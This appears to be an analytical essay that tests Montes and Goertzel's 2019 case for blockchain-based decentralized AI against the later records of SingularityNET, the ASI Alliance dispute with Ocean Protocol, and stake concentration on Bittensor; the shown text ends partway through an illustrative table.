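# Montes and Goertzel's 2019 case for decentralized AI networks, and how it has held up

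## What Montes and Goertzel argued in 2019

In decentralized artificial intelligence, many independent parties supply the models, data and computing power, and no single company runs the whole. Gabriel Axel Montes, a neuroscientist, and Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, made the case for it in *Distributed, decentralized, and democratized artificial intelligence* (2019). They argued that a handful of corporations dominated AI, and they proposed an open market for AI services, running on a blockchain, as the alternative. The paper appeared in *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* (volume 141, pages 354 to 358). It was online by 7 December 2018, when the Lifeboat Foundation (2018) reposted the abstract. *Artificial Intelligence and Innovation Ecosystem* (2026) cites it both for the claim that unequal conditions hold AI back and for the blockchain remedy.

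The paper's case study is SingularityNET, a blockchain-based marketplace for AI services. Goertzel was its chief executive, according to the Milken Institute's *Ben Goertzel*. He had founded it with David Hanson of Hanson Robotics and the blockchain specialist Simone Giacomelli, according to *Will Blockchain Help Democratize And Improve AI?* (The Innovator, 2017). Montes led the development of systems there, according to the California Institute for Human Science's *Gabriel Axel Montes, Ph.D*, though the biography gives no date for this work. It also places him working with Goertzel on artificial general intelligence (AGI) as early as 2017.

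In the abstract, Montes and Goertzel disclose Goertzel's role in SingularityNET and, in the same sentence, call it a "watershed project". The paper is therefore partly a founder's case for his own venture, which also had tokens to sell. The Innovator's article presented these tokens as an opportunity for early members, because their value would rise as the network grew. This doesn't make the argument wrong, but the case study can't count as independent evidence for it.

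### Blockchains, tokens and smart contracts

A blockchain, or distributed ledger, is a shared record of transactions that many computers keep, so that no single party can rewrite it. Yaga, Mell and colleagues (2018) explain the mechanism in *Blockchain Technology Overview*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A user cryptographically signs a transaction, computers on the network called nodes check it, and one node publishes it in a block with other transactions. Each block carries a cryptographic link to the block before it, so changing an old entry breaks the links that follow, and anyone with a copy can detect the change. To replace part of the record, an attacker has to produce blocks faster than everyone else combined. Anyone may read and write on a permissionless blockchain, while a permissioned one admits only approved members.

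A token is a tradable unit on a blockchain. AI networks use tokens for payment, rewards and voting. A smart contract is a program on the blockchain that automatically carries out an agreement, such as a payment. Every node that runs the contract must reach the same result, so the contract cannot look up outside information, and someone has to supply it. On permissionless networks, the user also pays for each run, and the length of a run is capped.

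A large AI model needs far more computing resources than a smart contract can provide, so it runs off-chain, on ordinary computers. The blockchain records only the payment or the listing, and contains no evidence of whether the work, such as a machine translation bought with tokens, was good. Yaga and colleagues make a similar point about physical goods, where a blockchain can record the purchase but cannot establish that the parcel was shipped.

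They also reject the popular saying that no one controls a blockchain. Developers write the software, and the nodes that publish blocks have significant power over everyone else. In 2013 a faulty release split Bitcoin's ledger into two competing versions, and the developers chose which one would survive. In 2016, after a thief exploited a flawed smart contract on Ethereum to take $50 million, a majority of users moved to a new version of the ledger that returned the money. Decentralization is therefore a matter of degree, and one has to look at each network to find out who holds how much power.

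The argument also relies on the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI that can handle the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023) credits Goertzel, Shane Legg and Peter Voss with coining the phrase in 2002 for a book title, although *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes a use by Gubrud from 1997. The 2025 paper also gives Goertzel's 2014 definition, a system of general scope that is "good at generalization across various goals and contexts". This definition sets no threshold, so a forecast about AGI in this sense is hard to score.

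### The argument, step by step

Montes and Goertzel argue in their abstract that an "oligopoly of centralized mega-corporations" dominates AI and serves the interests of its own stakeholders. Businesses everywhere now need AI services, but many lack the capital to develop their own. Independent developers could supply these services, but they lack visibility and a source of revenue, and there is no market connecting the two groups. Montes and Goertzel expect this uneven playing field to produce inequity, with bad consequences for humanity. They also object that AI lacks interoperability standards, which are common rules that let one system work with another.

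Their remedy is a market for AIs on a distributed ledger. They argue that it would allow a more equitable development of AI and AGI. It would also give AIs the infrastructure to act together, which they say would "significantly facilitate" the evolution of AI into an AGI that is both highly capable and beneficial.

The strongest version of the case is that the missing market must exist and must have no owner. That is the best reason to build it on a blockchain rather than as an ordinary online shop. Whoever owns a shop sets the fees and decides who may sell, and a very successful shop would become another member of the oligopoly. A blockchain lets strangers pay each other without a trusted intermediary, which Yaga and colleagues name as Bitcoin's main benefit.

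The step from a market to AGI depends on AIs hiring one another. According to SingularityNET's draft white paper, quoted in Bitcoin Magazine's *Creating Blockchain Based Network Interoperable Artificial Intelligences*, blockchain payments let AI agents exchange work and subcontract. Goertzel (2019) gave an example in an op-ed he wrote alone for the news site CoinDesk. A "Disease Analyst" agent must find which of some 25,000 human genes contribute to prostate cancer, but it has DNA from only a few hundred people. It asks for help from an "Analogy Master", an agent good at applying knowledge from one field to another. The Analogy Master knows no cancer biology, so a "Data Connector" supplies data on similar disorders in mice. The Analogy Master uses this data to draw indirect conclusions about humans, and the Disease Analyst finishes the analysis. Each agent could have a different owner, and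 the laboratory that ordered the analysis would not need to know about the subcontracting.

The premise about buyers is weaker than it looks, because a firm that cannot afford to build AI may still be able to rent it. The Innovator's article lists IBM, Amazon, Microsoft and Google as companies already selling AI over the cloud. The premise about standards is sound, but standards do not require a blockchain, and Goertzel concedes in the op-ed that corporations could have agents cooperate in the same way behind their own firewalls. Open entry does not guarantee equity either, because a few sellers may still take most of the money in a market where anyone can sell.

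The step to AGI requires the largest assumption. In Goertzel's example, much of the generality comes from the Analogy Master, an agent that can already reason across fields. The market puts that ability to use but doesn't explain where it comes from. The paper also claims that the AGI would be beneficial, not just capable, but its abstract offers no mechanism for this.

### Goertzel's own claims, 2017 to 2019

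Goertzel, not Montes, made a stronger claim in the press than the one in the abstract. In an October 2017 article in The Innovator, he said that "no company, no matter how large or smart" could provide as much AI cleverness as an energized community of developers in every country. The founders expected SingularityNET to become a formidable competitor to the corporate cloud providers.

In a 2018 interview for VentureBeat's *SingularityNET CEO says we need to democratize AI to survive it*, given while the Cambridge Analytica scandal was still in the news, Goertzel saw only two futures. Either massive corporations, in league with government agencies, would control everyone's data and superhuman AI, or a broad sampling of people around the world would develop them together. He dismissed a third option, a hundred noble geniuses on an island building a benevolent machine, citing the historical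 record of such schemes. He argued on essentially political grounds that AGI will do good if everyone takes part in guiding it.

He also said in that interview that Bitcoin and Ethereum "are oligopolies too", because a small number of large token holders control their markets. If control of the two best-known blockchains became concentrated, a blockchain alone does not keep control spread out, and the outcome depends on the rules each network adds. Goertzel said that SingularityNET's economic logic was specifically designed to prevent a takeover by a few parties. In a later essay, *The crusade against the oligopolies*, he conceded the general point, writing that decentralization is "not intrinsically a good thing".

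Goertzel's CoinDesk op-ed, from the end of 2019, is the most useful of these statements because it gives dates for its predictions. He acknowledged that no decentralized AI network yet had wide commercial adoption. By the end of 2020, he thought, there would likely be "exciting use cases" of large and small companies getting AI from a decentralized network instead of a centralized service. He expected real user adoption to begin that year, along with the first concrete steps toward joining AGI with decentralized AI. He cited Linux as a precedent, a free operating system that came to run much of the internet even though the foundation behind it never hired as many engineers as Microsoft or Apple.

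Goertzel told VentureBeat that the oligopoly was one of "data and AI processing power". A worldwide community brings developers, as it did for Linux, and the op-ed argues that individuals can bring their own data. But neither developers nor personal data supply processing power on the scale of a large corporation. The Linux precedent does not cover this part of the oligopoly, and Goertzel did not explain in these statements where the processing power would come from.

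### Diagnosis, advocacy and forecast

Evidence can confirm or correct Montes and Goertzel's claims about who dominated AI in 2018, who was shut out and which standards were missing. Their call for AI to take a decentralized path depends on values that readers can share or reject, so later events can't refute it.

Most of the paper's predictions are conditional on developers decentralizing AI, which would make its development more equitable and beneficial AGI easier to achieve. This makes the predictions quite safe, because they go untested if AI stays centralized. A failed network does count against the unstated belief that such networks can attract enough developers and customers to matter. The closest the abstract comes to an unconditional forecast is its hedged warning that the existing playing field has a "high potential" to lead to inequity. Goertzel's statements about the two futures,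 the superiority of a developer community and the year 2020 are unconditional, which makes them riskier and more informative.

### What "democratized" could mean

The word "democratized" in the paper's title needs a definition to judge the proposal against. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four things that people mean by it.

| Wider… | Meaning in Seger and colleagues | What the case for a decentralized market offered |
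|---|---|---|
| Use | More people can easily use AI | Services for firms that cannot build their own |
| Development | More people can help design and build AI | A place for independent developers to sell |
| Profits | The value that AI companies earn reaches people broadly and equitably | Income for developers and, in SingularityNET's plans, for people who sell their data |
| Governance | More people influence how AI is used, developed and shared | In SingularityNET's plans, votes on technical standards and on charitable "benefit tasks" |

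Montes and Goertzel's proposal fits use and development well, but profits and governance less closely. A market pays people who have something to sell, whereas the schemes Seger and colleagues discuss under profits, such as taxation or a binding promise by AI firms to donate windfall earnings, would reach people who sell nothing. The paper lists governance among its keywords, but its abstract describes no procedure for making decisions. The account of voting comes from Goertzel's interviews and The Innovator's article. Members of a network are also self-selected, and Seger and colleagues warn that such participants have only a weak claim to speak for the public.

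They give governance precedence because the four aims can conflict. An AI tool for discovering drugs can also discover toxins, and the public, if it had a say, might well vote to restrict it. A permissionless market is poorly suited to enforcing that restriction because, as Yaga and colleagues note, a blockchain network can enforce rules for transactions but not a code of conduct for its users. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, likewise hold that democratizing AI effectively requires democratic governance.

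Montes and Goertzel were no vaguer about democratizing AI than many other researchers, and they at least named a mechanism. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) examined machine-learning papers that use the term and found that 59% did not state how the democratizing would happen and 75% did not state its purpose.

### The testable claims

Ten claims are specific enough to check against the record. Only Goertzel's forecast for 2020 carries a date, and none carries a number.

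1. A few large corporations dominate AI. (Both authors; diagnosis. The abstract names no firms and no measure of dominance.)
2. Firms without the capital to build AI are poorly served by the existing supply. (Both authors, by implication; diagnosis.)
3. An open market on a blockchain brings independent developers customers and income. (Both authors, by implication; conditional forecast.)
4. Such a market gives AI systems the means to work together that they lack. (Both authors; conditional forecast.)
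5. Decentralizing AI makes its development more equitable. (Both authors; conditional forecast, to judge separately for use, development, profits and governance.)
6. Coordination among many AIs significantly helps to bring about AGI that is capable and beneficial. (Both authors; conditional forecast.)
7. No company can match the AI that a worldwide community of developers produces. (Goertzel alone, 2017; unconditional forecast.)
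8. SingularityNET becomes a formidable competitor to the corporate cloud providers. (Goertzel and his co-founders, 2017; unconditional forecast.)
9. Control of advanced AI goes either to corporations in league with governments or to broad participation, with no other outcome. (Goertzel alone, 2018; unconditional forecast.)
10. By the end of 2020, companies large and small get AI services from a decentralized network, real user adoption begins, and the first concrete steps join AGI with decentralized AI. (Goertzel alone, 2019; unconditional forecast, though he called the company use cases only likely.)

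## Did an open market attract developers and buyers? SingularityNET's record

SingularityNET built the market that Montes and Goertzel described, and it was still running in 2026. But there is little sign that it attracted many outside developers or paying customers. The evidence is patchy because no first-hand count of the marketplace's services, outside developers, paid calls or revenue seems to be public.

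### How a purchase works

To sell on SingularityNET, a developer lists a service in the registry, a smart contract on the blockchain. Customers can search the registry by organization, service name or tag, according to SingularityNET's contract repository. The AI model stays on an ordinary server, alongside a helper program called the daemon. The daemon handles authorization and payment on the blockchain and passes each request to the model, according to the software directory Ecosyste.ms.

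The customer pays through an escrow contract, a smart contract that holds tokens until the provider has earned them. A separate blockchain transaction for every call would be slow, and the fee could easily exceed the price of the call. SingularityNET therefore uses payment channels, a general technique explained in CSIRO's *Payment Channel (aka., State Channel)*. The customer and provider exchange signed messages off-chain, and the blockchain records only the final balance.

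A hypothetical customer wants 1,000 machine translations at 0.05 tokens each. The customer locks 100 tokens in a channel with an expiry date. With the first call, the customer sends the provider a signed authorization to withdraw 0.05 tokens. The second call includes an authorization for 0.10 tokens, the total so far, which replaces the first.

| Calls so far | Latest signed total | Customer's remaining tokens |
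|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 99.95 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 99.90 |
| 500 | 25 | 75 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 50 |

After the last call, the provider submits only the final authorization and collects 50 tokens in one transaction. The customer can spend the other 50 on more calls, or take them back once the channel expires. If each blockchain transaction had a fee of 0.50 tokens, paying for every call separately would cost 500 tokens in fees for translations worth 50. The channel needs one transaction to lock the tokens and one to collect them, so the fees total 1 token.

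The channel also limits how much two strangers can lose to each other. If the provider accepts an authorization and sends nothing back, the customer stops signing and loses only 0.05 tokens. The provider stops translating if the customer stops signing. The provider can't withdraw more than the customer has signed for, and must collect it before the expiry date. But the contract checks only a signature and an amount, so the provider gets paid even if the translations are bad.

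### Services that hire one another

An AI service can also buy from other services. A service that summarizes foreign news, for example, could open a channel to a translation service and pay for each article without human involvement. The Sociable's *SingularityNET launches decentralized AI marketplace* reported in 2019 that Goertzel expected such cooperation to produce a quasi "society of minds", more intelligent as a whole than any single member.

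Payment is the easier part. The news service also has to find a translator, supply the text in a format the translator accepts, and decide whether the price and speed are acceptable. SingularityNET's planned solution is AI-DSL, a language for describing services precisely enough that software can choose and combine them automatically. On the project's page, *ai-dsl*, its developers call the work so far "mostly exploratory". The first phase, reported in May 2021, dealt with trivial properties of services that do simple arithmetic. The second, reported in October 2022, moved on to textbook learning algorithms such as linear regression.

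The developers also asked Project Catalyst, the Cardano blockchain's community fund, to pay for a demonstration application that would warn readers about fake news. They wanted users, and ultimately the services themselves, to build new AIs as easily as connecting Lego pieces. In March 2026, SingularityNET's *Technology Platform* page still listed AI-DSL as part of the platform's "next phase". So services can pay one another, but choosing and connecting them still seems to need a programmer. Goertzel's 2019 example of a cancer-analysis agent that finds its own subcontractors depends on automating that work.

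### The planned reputation system

In its February 2019 Whitepaper 2.0, SingularityNET (2019) described a network that would reward "beneficial players". The network has to tell these players apart from cheats, even though many participants are anonymous. Kolonin, Goertzel and colleagues (2019) published an algorithm for this the same month, in *A Reputation System for Marketplaces*. They were especially worried about sellers who inflate their own ratings by trading in fake services.

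Their algorithm, "weighted liquid rank", gives a rating more weight if the rater paid more and has a better reputation. A simplified version would multiply the rating, the payment and the rater's reputation. A buyer with a reputation of 0.8 who gives a top rating of 1 after spending 50 tokens adds 0.8 × 50 × 1 = 40 points to the seller's score. A fake account with a reputation of 0.01 that does the same adds 0.5 points, so a cheat would need 80 such accounts to match one respected customer. The size of the payment is a weak defense by itself, because a seller who buys from himself gets the money back and loses only the fees. The algorithm therefore has to rely mainly on the rater's reputation, which also gives honest newcomers little influence.

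A follow-up from May 2019, *A Reputation System for Multi-Agent Marketplaces* by Kolonin, Goertzel and colleagues, used simulations to study whether a reputation system protects buyers from scams and rates sellers fairly. *A Reputation System for Market Security and Equity* (2022) simulated 1,000 agents trading ten goods over six months. When buyers and sellers were separate groups, as they mostly are on Amazon, the system rated honest agents accurately, weeded out scammers and reduced losses. The researchers also simulated a market in which 90% of participants both bought and sold, which is closer to what SingularityNET planned. These results are encouraging, but the simulated scammers used only the tactics the researchers gave them.

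### From the token sale to the second beta

SingularityNET raised $36 million in a token sale in December 2017, more than a year before its beta marketplace opened on 28 February 2019. The sale showed that investors had high hopes for the network, but not how many businesses wanted to buy AI there.

The marketplace was for companies and developers that needed AI in their own systems, and they paid in SingularityNET's token, which was confusingly also named AGI. According to The Sociable, the project expected its blockchain foundation to become critical only later, once AI was more powerful. That made the marketplace hard to sell, because a business in 2019 had to put up with the inconvenience of tokens right away for a benefit that might come years later.

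The second beta followed in September 2019, with free trials, tools for programmers and a plan to accept PayPal. Goertzel predicted "massive adoption of the platform as 2019 and 2020 unfold" in the announcement, which is preserved in The Bitcoin Street Journal's *SingularityNET releases V2 Beta of decentralized AI marketplace*. One service, developed with Mozi AI Health, linked genetic results to biomedical databases. Another, described as a "popular favorite", generated tweets in the style of Donald Trump, using a model that SingularityNET's own team had trained.

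The announcement also mentions a recent partnership with the People's Insurance Company of China, a large insurer that planned to use SingularityNET's AI tools in its car and farm insurance. The partnership was with the foundation behind the network, and the announcement does not describe any purchases on the open market.

Kumar, Finley and colleagues (2020), in *Marketplace for AI Models*, surveyed 24 AI marketplaces that were open or under development in March 2020. They listed SingularityNET as decentralized and still in beta, and gave no figure for its services. None of the marketplaces already open offered more than 24 models, so they concluded that none had been widely adopted. They favor decentralized marketplaces, so they had no reason to understate the success of one. Seventeen of the 24 marketplaces were centralized, which suggests that selling AI models through a marketplace was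 difficult with or without a blockchain.

Goertzel's forecast of massive adoption was wrong. Five years later, in 2025, an academic review still described usage of such platforms as modest.

### The marketplace in 2026

Mafrur's 2025 review, *AI-Based Crypto Tokens*, reports that SingularityNET expanded from Ethereum to Cardano and other blockchains to increase its capacity and cut transaction costs. Payment channels already reduced the burden of Ethereum's fees, as *A Review on Building Blocks of Decentralized Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes, but customers and providers still pay fees when they open and settle a channel. Cheaper transactions help existing customers but do little to attract companies that have no reason to visit the marketplace.

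By June 2026 customers were paying in FET, the token that replaced SingularityNET's own after a merger with other networks, according to Alchemy's *SingularityNET*. Developers were still maintaining the software, and Ecosyste.ms records an update to the daemon's code on 1 March 2026. In May 2026, seven years after the launch, SingularityNET still called the marketplace a beta on its developer portal. According to the portal, the marketplace shows a curated set of the services in the registry, so someone decides what most customers see, even if anyone can register.

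In September 2026, API Evangelist's independent profile, *SingularityNET*, rated the marketplace's public interface "thin", at 32.6 out of 100, and scored its readiness for AI agents at 20 out of 100. A person can read the documentation, but software can use little of it directly. The scores don't measure sales, but they count against a market whose main attraction was that AIs would buy services there on their own.

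It is also unclear how much of the supply comes from independent developers. According to the crypto data company DIA, some comes from SingularityNET's own spin-offs, which it finances and advises. In February 2025 IT Brief UK reported that SingularityNET had given over $1 million to 16 projects working toward AGI and had partnered with Bitgrit, a network of more than 35,000 AI engineers, to improve the marketplace. These figures reflect the effort to recruit developers, but not how many of the engineers ever listed a service or earned anything from it.

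According to SingularityNET's product listing on SoftwareOne, the platform tracks successful calls, so better numbers should exist. But *SingularityNET (AGIX)'s 2024 Report Highlights Advances in AI and AGI* (Morano, 2025) gives no count of services, calls or customers. The summary does report a $53 million investment in a supercomputer and the acquisition of 170,000 hours of audio for a music project.

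The escrow contract has a public address on Ethereum's main network, so anyone could add up the tokens that providers have collected there. The total would not show the number of calls, since one transaction may settle a single call or a thousand. It would also include any tokens that developers spent on their own services.

Token prices can't substitute for such a count. Mafrur cites research which found that AI-themed tokens rose after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, with peak gains of more than 41% within two weeks. ChatGPT didn't run on any of these networks, so investors were responding to excitement about AI rather than to use of the networks.

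SingularityNET has meanwhile moved into a different business, renting out processors and access to AI models. Chainwire's press release *ASI:Cloud Exits Beta And Starts Delivering Enterprise-Grade AI Workloads* (2025) announced the service, for which SingularityNET supplies the software and its partner CUDOS runs the computers. Prices start at $0.07 per million input tokens (short pieces of text). The service may well be more useful to customers than the original catalogue, but its models come from large corporations, and include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma. The release includes no usage figures either.

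### Why customers stayed away

Mafrur, a finance researcher at Macquarie University, compared the designs and business models of ten token projects. The work is a review, so its explanations for weak demand are plausible but untested.

One explanation is that developers don't want to list services where there are no customers, and customers don't visit a market with little to buy. Every new marketplace has this problem, but a large cloud company can use its existing customers and capital to overcome it. SingularityNET had money from its token sale and used free trials, grants and in-house services to get started. Kumar and colleagues add that even after a successful sale, the buyer and seller can leave the marketplace out and deal directly. That should be particularly easy when the seller already runs the model on a separate server.

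Mafrur also points to competition from free models. Many of the services on these networks hardly differ from what developers can get through ordinary web services or download from public collections such as Hugging Face. The established cloud companies also offer free tiers and customer support, while blockchain overhead may make a decentralized service considerably more expensive. Competition from free models is probably the most serious commercial problem, because better software can make buying easier but can't give customers a reason to pay for something they can get free.

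Digital wallets are another deterrent. A customer has to set up a wallet, buy tokens and understand roughly how a blockchain works before buying any AI. SingularityNET saw this early, which led to the PayPal plan of 2019. Its SoftwareOne listing offers payment in ordinary currency, but the developer portal's instructions for newcomers still include creating and funding a wallet. ASI:Cloud launched in December 2025 with payment in FET or stablecoins (tokens that hold a steady value against a currency such as the dollar), and payment in ordinary currency was "coming soon".

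Mafrur is more favorable about SingularityNET in particular, describing its adoption as "gradual yet steadily expanding", with applications in medical research, translation, robotics and finance. This is compatible with modest usage, since a small market can grow steadily and remain small, but Mafrur gives no counts to support either description. One of the two main examples is Rejuve, a project on aging, and Goertzel wrote the white paper that Mafrur cites for it. The example shows activity around SingularityNET but is weak evidence of demand from people outside the project.

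### Checking work done off-chain

The remaining explanation is a lack of trust. A provider could charge the translation customer for a large, expensive model but secretly run a small, cheap one. The output would still look like a translation, and the escrow contract would pay in full. Customers of a big cloud company can't inspect the computation either, but they have a contract, a support desk and a company with a reputation to protect. An anonymous seller on an open market may offer none of these.

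The surest way to check a result is to run the computation again, but the customer then pays twice and needs a second computer that can be trusted. Mafrur discusses another option, in which several providers do the same task and are paid only if their results agree. With three providers, the 1,000 translations would cost 150 tokens instead of 50, more than the customer locked in the channel. Agreement is also harder to establish for translations than for a question such as whether a photograph contains a cat, because three good translations of a paragraph will almost never match word for word.

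Zero-knowledge proofs let a provider prove mathematically that a particular model produced a particular output from a given input, but for now they work only for lightweight models. Trusted execution environments are sealed areas of a processor that can certify which program ran inside them. They can handle larger jobs, but the customer has to trust the chip manufacturer. Both methods verify only that the promised model ran, so an honest provider with a bad model would still pass.

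The problem is less severe for cheap, repeated purchases. If 10% of the translations are bad and a bilingual customer checks 20 at random, the chance of finding at least one bad one is about 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰). The customer can then stop paying. This doesn't help someone who buys a single genetic analysis and can't judge it. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the marketplace arrange independent assessments of models, which would help such buyers a great deal. But somebody would have to choose the assessors, which would bring back some of the central authority that the blockchain was supposed to make unnecessary.

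### Goertzel's later defense

Goertzel still argues for decentralized AI. In UX Magazine's undated interview *Ben Goertzel on the Decentralization of AI*, he accepts that big technology companies dominate model development. But he sees a growing tension between centralized control and open systems, which he compares to the one that shaped the internet. His case now relies less on the marketplace and more on two newer projects, Hyperon and ASI:Chain.

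Hyperon is a software framework for AGI research that combines neural networks with logic systems and evolutionary learning. If this combination worked much better than neural networks alone, Goertzel would have something the free models do not offer. So far, Hyperon is a research tool. SingularityNET's 2024 report listed an alpha (early test) release, and Mitchell (2025), in *SingularityNET launches open-source AI platforms to decentralise development*, reported that Hyperon was still in alpha in November 2025. Goertzel cited "major technical milestones" in speed and scale and acknowledged that work remained.

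ASI:Chain is a new blockchain that its developers want billions of AI agents to use. In November 2025 it was a development network where programmers could transfer test assets. Wider testing was planned before it opened to the public.

The idea of agents as customers has held up better than the original marketplace. In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied 66 million payments by AI agents on 16 blockchains over 157 days. The payments totaled $6.1 million and averaged about 9 cents, the kind of small purchase SingularityNET designed its channels for. The figures cover many services and don't count SingularityNET separately, but they show that agents now buy things on open networks.

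Ramji and colleagues also found that choosing a trustworthy provider remains a core challenge, seven years after SingularityNET published its reputation algorithm. Their proposal rates a seller by following payments outward from providers the buyer already trusts, so even many fake accounts have little effect on the rating if they have no connection to those providers. In simulated attacks, these ratings were about 23 times harder to manipulate than those from a standard method based on similarities between buyers.

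## Do token networks spread control, and can they train strong models?

Goertzel, who called Bitcoin and Ethereum oligopolies in 2018, wanted to keep SingularityNET from becoming one. He told VentureBeat that everyone with an AI on the network should vote on how the AIs exchange information, because he didn't want SingularityNET to be "the expert committee" that decides. The record of token networks since then suggests that control is hard to spread, even when anyone can join.

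### Who governs SingularityNET

A foundation runs SingularityNET. Goertzel was its chief executive in 2024 and also headed the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance, according to *Artificial Superintelligence Alliance announces revised timeline for token merger*. *Three-Body Problem* (2024), an analysis of the merger by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that many blockchain projects have a similar structure. A non-profit foundation looks after the network, and token holders vote on proposals that would change its fundamentals. Such votes normally count tokens rather than people, so one large holder can outvote many small ones.

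SingularityNET's token holders have some power, since the network needed approval from a supermajority of them to join the Alliance. But their legal protection is weak. A company's directors have a fiduciary duty to act in the interests of the company and its shareholders. Mayer Brown points out that the foundations and the Alliance's council owe no such duty to token holders.

### The Alliance

In March 2024 SingularityNET formed the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance with Fetch.ai, a platform for AI agents, and Ocean Protocol, a data exchange. The three networks agreed to share one token, at a combined value of about $7.5 billion, but each kept its own foundation, staff and treasury. Ocean joined without asking its token holders, while Fetch.ai held three votes.

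The proposed council's four members were Fetch.ai's founder Humayun Sheikh, Goertzel, and Ocean's co-founders Trent McConaghy and Bruce Pon. Admitting a new project, issuing more tokens or amending the council's constitution would require approval by two-thirds of the council and a majority vote of the token holders. Each of the three foundations would then have to ratify the decision. Two-thirds of four people means three votes, so any two members, including the two from Ocean, could block a change.

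These vetoes made it hard to take over the Alliance, but they gave the partners no control over one another's treasuries, where the trouble started.

The shared token was Fetch.ai's FET under a new name. Holders of the other two tokens could exchange them for it at fixed rates, with each OCEAN, Ocean's token, converting to 0.433226 FET. The Block's *Ocean Protocol withdraws from AI token alliance with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET* reports that holders had converted about 81% of all OCEAN by the time Ocean left, on 9 October 2025. Ocean said it wanted independent funding and a token whose supply it could reduce by buying tokens back and destroying them.

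### The dispute over 286 million FET

In May 2023 Ocean set aside 719 million OCEAN, 51% of the supply, "for community incentives", according to ASI Alliance's *To the ASI & Ocean Communities*. The tokens went into a multi-signature wallet, which several keyholders jointly control. The partners' joint plan of April 2024 again earmarked about 700 million OCEAN for incentives.

A group called oceanDAO was in charge of Ocean's community funds. It was a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), which is supposed to govern itself through its members' votes and smart contracts. In June 2025 oceanDAO moved its assets to Ocean Expeditions, a new Cayman Islands entity with Pon as its sole director. On 1 July the keyholders converted 661 million OCEAN into about 286 million FET. That was more than half of all the OCEAN ever converted, so the 81% figure is a poor measure of how many ordinary holders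 wanted the merger.

The blockchain analytics firm Bubblemaps then traced the tokens. Unchained's *Ocean Protocol accused of dumping $120 million in Fetch.ai tokens* reports that nearly 270 million FET had gone to the exchange Binance or to a private dealer by 14 October. Ocean says about $22.4 million was raised for its community. A transfer to an exchange is not necessarily a sale, but the gap between $120 million and $22.4 million is large, and the public ledger doesn't show the reason for it.

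Fetch.ai says Ocean misled its partners and its own community. Fetch.ai and three token holders filed a class action in New York on 4 November 2025, described in CryptoSlate's *Crypto's flagship AI project fractures*. They allege that Ocean sold about 263 million FET, more than 10% of the FET in circulation, after promising the tokens for community rewards, and that the sales pushed down the price. They also say a small group always controlled oceanDAO, which Ocean had called "fully decentralized and autonomous".

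Ocean denies this, according to Okoth's *Ocean Protocol Denies Token Theft Allegations as ASI Alliance Rift Deepens* (2025). The foundation says the tokens belong to Ocean Expeditions, which it says is independent and never signed the merger agreement. It also accuses Fetch.ai of withholding 110.9 million FET owed to the bridge, the contract through which holders convert OCEAN. At the fixed rate, that would cover about 256 million OCEAN, nearly all the tokens still unconverted.

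The Alliance didn't spread control widely either. In ASI Alliance's *From the Board of Directors of Superintelligence Alliance LTD*, the board called Ocean's conduct an apparent breach of contract and announced that it would suspend the bridge for converting OCEAN to FET. More than 37,000 addresses still held OCEAN, but the board announced no vote before the suspension. It did take legal advice on whether to let the community decide what to do with the missing 110 million FET, including destroying them.

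A settlement looked close for a while. On 24 October, the news site Cointelegraph reported that Ocean would return about $120 million in FET, in a post preserved in Bubblemaps' *Ocean Protocol FET dump* (2025). Fetch.ai sued eleven days later. According to Law360's *Fetch Compute, Inc. et al v. Pon et al* (2025), Ocean's founders argued in February 2026 that the New York court has no jurisdiction over defendants in Romania and Germany or over the decentralized organization. No ruling or settlement seems to have followed. OCEAN trades separately again, with a supply of about 268 million, according to Ocean Protocol's *The Ocean Token*.

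Whoever wins, the dispute shows a limit of the ledger. Anyone could use it to see the tokens move, but not to find out who had approved the transfer or whether they had the right to. Sheikh offered $250,000 to anyone who could identify oceanDAO's keyholders. The Alliance has also asked Ocean to point to a community vote that authorized the conversion. That request is fair, but the partners would have done better to raise the question before the merger.

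### How Bittensor pays for AI work

Bittensor is a bigger test of whether open entry spreads control, because it continuously pays many anonymous suppliers. It consists of subnets, separate markets for particular AI tasks such as generating text or images. In each subnet, miners do the work and validators score it. The network continually creates new tokens, called TAO, and divides each subnet's share among the miners (41%), the validators (41%) and the subnet's owner (18%). Token holders who don't want to score work can lend their stake to a validator and take part of the earnings.

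Validators with more stake have more influence over the scores. For each miner, the network finds the highest score supported by validators who together hold at least half the stake, and it cuts any higher score to that level. Suppose three validators hold 60%, 30% and 10% of the stake. The largest gives a miner 0.2, and the other two give 0.9. Only 40% of the stake supports 0.9, so the network cuts both high scores to 0.2. If the three had equal stakes, two-thirds of the stake would support 0.9 and the network would keep the high scores.

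This rule prevents a minority from inflating the scores of miners it favors. It also lets a validator with most of the stake hold down any miner's score, whatever the others think, so the system is no more decentralized than the ownership of its stake. Validators earn more when they agree with the stake-weighted majority, so a small validator who spots an underrated miner has a financial reason not to score it higher.

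### Who holds the stake

In *Bittensor Protocol*, Lui and Sun (2025) measured how stake was distributed, using daily records of all 64 subnets from 20 March 2023 to 12 February 2025, covering 121,567 wallets. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held about 90% of the stake. The richest 1% held less than half in only three subnets. In more than half of the subnets, under 1% of the wallets could form a majority.

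Lui and Sun work at FLock.io, which develops a rival blockchain-based platform for training AI and could benefit from unfavorable findings. But their data come from a public blockchain, so anyone can recalculate the figures.

They use two standard measures of concentration, the Gini coefficient and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). The Gini coefficient measures inequality, from 0 when everyone has the same amount to nearly 1 when one party has everything. It is the sum of the absolute differences in holdings between every ordered pair of wallets, divided by twice the square of the number of wallets, times the average holding. The HHI is the sum of each wallet's squared share. It equals 1 if a single wallet holds everything, and 1 divided by the number of wallets if they all hold the same amount.

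If four wallets hold 70, 10, 10 and 10 tokens, the largest differs from each of the others by 60. Counting each pair in both directions gives six differences of 60, or 360 in total. The Gini coefficient divides that total by twice the square of the number of wallets times the average holding, which gives 360 ÷ (2 × 4² × 25) = 0.45. The HHI is 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.52.

| Hypothetical holdings | Gini | HHI |
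|---|---|---|
| Four wallets with 25 tokens each | 0 | 0.25 |
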